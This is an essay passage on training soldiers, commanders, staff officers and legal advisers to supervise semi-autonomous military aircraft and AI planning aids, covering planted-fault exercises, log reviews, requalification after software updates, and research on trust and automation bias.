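Instructors should also vary the faults. Airline pilots who practise simulated failures in an unpredictable order, with changing details, can take longer to identify them during practice but handle a later surprise better than pilots who rehearse the same announced failures. *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* reports that pilots who were more strongly startled by simulated events also processed information more slowly. A supervisor with 20 seconds to intervene has little time to recover from being startled.

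### Cutting the link and reading the logs

An instructor can cut the radio link without warning and ask the trainee supervisor to write down what the aircraft are now doing. The trainee should work this out from the order and the lost-link settings. For example, the aircraft are still searching, their permission to attack will expire in ten minutes, and they will be back by 18:00. When the link returns, the trainee compares this answer with the recorded flights. The commander should take part because the exercise also tests the order. If the aircraft circled for an hour because the order didn't cover what to do when a question went unanswered, whoever wrote the order is at fault.

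In the review after the exercise, trainees first describe what happened from memory. The instructor then replays the machine's log to show where their account differs. Instructors should judge decisions by what trainees could have known at the time, since a sensible decision about a variable system will sometimes turn out badly.

Over several exercises, the logs also show whether the person or the machine is right more often. This comparison may be the most valuable use of the logs. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, a review, describes experiments by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues in which people trusted an unfamiliar aid at first but, after working with it, used it too little, even when it outperformed them. Continuous feedback comparing its performance with theirs eliminated this under-use. For the search aircraft, a log might show that the classifier is more accurate than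 the supervisor in the open but less accurate under trees.

Logs are a better guide to trust than questionnaires. The 2017 survey describes a flying experiment in which the reliability of the pilots' information affected the outcome but did not measurably change how much trust they reported.

### What operators, commanders, staffs and lawyers each need

| Role | What the person has to judge | A suitable exercise |
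|---|---|---|
| Operator | Whether a turn or report is normal, and whether there is time to act | Repeated runs and planted faults |
| Commander | Whether the bound covers the mission, and how much to delegate | Write one order and see 100 simulated outcomes |
| Staff officer | Whether an AI-drafted plan deserves to go forward | Find planted errors in a plan and its sources |
| Legal adviser | Whether the expected errors and available checks satisfy the law | Review a test report that omits a condition or covers an old version |

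Commanders need to see many simulated outcomes of an order because a single simulated day can easily mislead them. Even at a failure rate of 1 per cent per sortie, most days pass without a failure, so a commander who rehearses one day will probably conclude that the order was sound. Devitt notes that practice can, up to a point, speed up habitual ethical responses but not careful deliberation, which is another reason for commanders to rehearse with their lawyers.

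A staff officer faces a different problem, because many plans can't be checked against a right answer. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), a commentary from the US Army War College, borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries. Identifying a vehicle is a puzzle because someone can go and look, while an enemy general's intentions for next week are a mystery. A plan based on a guess about those intentions may fail even if it was the best plan available. Pfaff wants commanders and staffs to judge whether people and AI together are noticing the relevant facts, producing plausible explanations and revising those explanations when events contradict them.

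Teaching staffs to question the assumptions in an AI-drafted plan is a reasonable aim, but it is hard to grade. An instructor could give a staff a plan that assumes the enemy will defend a bridge, then send reports that the enemy is leaving it. The instructor would grade the staff on how many reports arrive before someone questions the assumption.

Legal advisers need to read the aircraft's test report critically, though they don't need to learn to fly the aircraft. One exercise is to give them a rate measured for the classifier near the front and ask whether it supports attacks in the rear district, where most of the classifier's reports would be wrong.

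### People as handlers

In July 2026 Wood proposed that people working with opaque AI systems act as handlers, as soldiers do with military dogs. A pet's owner often trusts it more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about why animals behave as they do. Wood concludes that familiarity matters more than a technical explanation, so handlers should stay with a system for its whole life.

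Wood proposes that soldiers join the development of an AI system they will use. They would learn what data it is trained on, watch its mistakes, and try to trick or break it. In the field, they would judge whether conditions suit the system, and halt a strike that endangered too many civilians. Afterwards, they would help technicians trace any failure and have some say in retraining. Wood objects to the usual practice of giving soldiers a finished system, because they would not know which signs precede a mistake.

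The proposal's best feature is its emphasis on having trainees try to make the system fail. A supervisor who has spent a week fooling the classifier with tarpaulins and branches will probably check reports from under trees more carefully. But the analogy with dog handlers is weak when software changes. A dog changes little from one day to the next, while an update can change all 20 aircraft overnight. Supervisors who rely on their experience with the old version may then look for errors in the wrong places.

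Since the aircraft are copies of one another, handlers should get to know a software version rather than an airframe. Wood makes a similar suggestion, to pair each handler with a program that technicians load into an aircraft before a mission. Wood's concern is that soldiers can become attached to a machine and risk their lives for it, even though it is replaceable. One bomb-disposal soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot.

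Wood also expects experienced handlers to develop reliable gut feelings about when a system will fail. People develop such feelings when they see mistakes promptly. A dog's handler sees it bolt, but an aircraft's handler may not learn that it falsely reported a missile launcher unless someone visits the site. Without the kind of log review described above, handlers who work with the aircraft for years might grow confident without getting much better at predicting its failures.

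The other difficulty is that a developer can accommodate a few soldiers for several months, but not everyone who will eventually supervise the aircraft. A force could send a small group to take part in development and then teach the rest, who would get some of the knowledge second-hand. Wood calls the proposal a sketch and leaves such institutional problems to later work. The proposal looks most practical for a few high-risk weapons and least practical for cheap drones that change every week.

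### When an update should require requalification

Supervisors should requalify when an update changes their job, regardless of how much code it changes. Engineers might rewrite the whole route planner without changing the range of routes it produces, but a small retraining run might shift the classifier's errors from wooded areas to open fields.

| What the update changes | A reasonable response |
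|---|---|
| Nothing that supervisors see or check | A written notice |
| The range of normal behaviour, or where errors occur | A short session of repeated runs and planted faults |
| Target classes, permission to act or the lost-link procedure | Full requalification before anyone uses it |

A squadron can find out which response it needs by having a few qualified supervisors oversee the new version in trials with planted faults. If they used to stop 27 faults out of 30 and now stop 20, the other supervisors probably need training too. A fall from 27 to 26 could easily be chance.

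Airline pilots already take "differences training" when they move to a new variant of an aircraft they fly. For the Boeing 737 MAX, that training left out a new automatic flight-control function, which Boeing also did not describe in the pilots' manuals. Nobody had told the crew of Lion Air Flight 610 about the function when a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered it in October 2018, and all 189 people aboard died.

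Requalifying supervisors after every update would also be a mistake. A four-hour session for each weekly update would take a tenth of a 40-hour week, and supervisors would soon treat it as a formality. A force could instead release the changes that affect supervisors together once a month, except for urgent fixes such as one for a new decoy.

### Current American programmes

The US Air Force has assigned an Experimental Operations Unit, a squadron-sized group at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, to work out how to use its uncrewed fighter aircraft. These collaborative combat aircraft are semi-autonomous and fly alongside crewed fighters. In a July exercise at nearby Creech, the unit refuelled and relaunched the YFQ-44A and loaded it with inert missiles, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026).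 Dutch personnel attended. MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise* reports that the unit's commander wanted to operate the aircraft outside a traditional test environment, and that official testers collected data as the unit worked.

This is fairly close to the case of Wood's handlers, because the people who will use the aircraft take part while the design can still change. Next, four of the aircraft left for Florida in early December to join crewed fighters in Exercise Emerald Flag, their first large-scale exercise (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*). Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, the unit's director of operations, expects small steps like this to build "intangibles like trust" and considers those lessons as valuable as finding out whether the radio works. But the Air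 Force wants at least 500 of the aircraft by 2032, so most of their future operators will have to learn from the unit's procedures instead of its experience.

The US Army is creating new careers for drone specialists. Military Times' *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare* (2026) describes the first ten robotics technicians, who joined the new specialty in October. They complete a 19-week course in which they build drones that navigate without GPS or radio, and then advise commanders at brigade level. The Army made this a separate job because special forces soldiers already had too much to learn. Junior soldiers have their own drone specialty, called 15X. Nieberg's *The Army's new drone-first soldiers are already graduating from training school* (2026) puts its intake at about 30 a week, or some 1,500 a year if that pace holds.

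Army officers can apply for a third specialty, 49B, in AI and machine learning. Selection began in January 2026. USBE and Information Technology's *Army establishes 49B AI/ML career path* says selected officers get graduate-level training and practice in building, deploying and maintaining AI systems. The Decoder's *US Army creates dedicated AI officer career track* says the Army may open the specialty to warrant officers.

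These specialists should make it easier for a commander to get a clear explanation of what a failure rate means. Everyone else still needs training, because a brigade has several thousand soldiers and the technician may be elsewhere when an aircraft turns towards a village. Technology may help with some of that training. Anania, a research psychologist at a US Navy training centre, discusses simulated crew members, uncrewed teammates designed to calibrate trust, and aids for dividing tasks between people and machines.

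### How far soldiers trust AI

Soldiers bring opinions about AI to their training. Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow found in *Artificial Intelligence and US Military Cadets' Attitudes about Future War* (2024) that cadets preferred directing machines to taking direction from them. Under most doctrine, soldiers direct the machines. In practice the distinction can blur. An officer who works through a ranked list of targets from Maven has formal authority over the software, but the list largely determines the officer's work for the day. Instructors should discuss this openly, since a cadet who resents the list may reject good recommendations along with bad ones.

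A stated preference is weak evidence of what someone will do in combat, and civilians are an imperfect substitute for soldiers. In *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, Kox compared how the two groups responded when an AI agent tried to repair trust after an error and found that the effects differed, which is a reason for caution about Johnson's experiment and the periscope study. Trust repair is also a design problem, because if an agent's message restores a soldier's trust but the agent's error rate has not changed, the soldier's trust may be worse calibrated than before.

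In one experiment in the 2017 survey, pilots were more inclined than students to use an automated aid, but both groups reacted similarly when its reliability changed. The better military studies measure trust and performance together. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, by Brewer, Baker and colleagues, reports both measures from a 2020 US Army experiment at Fort Carson, where crews operated crewed vehicles alongside armed uncrewed ones in live-fire gunnery.

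### Whether reliance on AI erodes judgment

Officers learn to judge confused situations through repeated practice, much of which AI may take over. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) call this skill *coup d'œil*, Clausewitz's term for seeing quickly what matters when information is incomplete or deceptive. They fear that officers will get used to deferring to software, and that shared models will give them all the same blind spots. Pfaff adds that mental skills can decay until they are too difficult to recover when needed.

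The worry is plausible, but showing a decline would take repeated tests of the same officers. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat also cite research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even when the recommendations were demonstrably wrong. The West Point cadets in the automation-bias experiment seldom followed wrong advice, so that range can't hold everywhere. AI can also give officers practice that few commanders have ever had, such as fighting the same battle 100 times in simulation to see how often their plan works.

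Brittain-Hale and Soldaat propose several remedies for military academies, including written accounts of a commander's reasoning, exercises in challenging AI recommendations, and training to continue working without computers. A headquarters could easily adapt the first by having an officer write down an assessment before opening the AI's. Reviewers can later use the record to check whether the AI improved the officer's assessment. At ten minutes each, 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, but a random sample of 20 would take just over three.

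A force also has to choose which skills to preserve. Staff officers need to be able to notice when a target list looks wrong, and to move a brigade by map and radio after an enemy has cut off the network, but it may not matter if they get slower at formatting orders. A headquarters could plan one exercise every few months without AI and have the same outside officers grade the plans each time. If the planning gets slower or the plans get worse, the commander can schedule more practice without AI.
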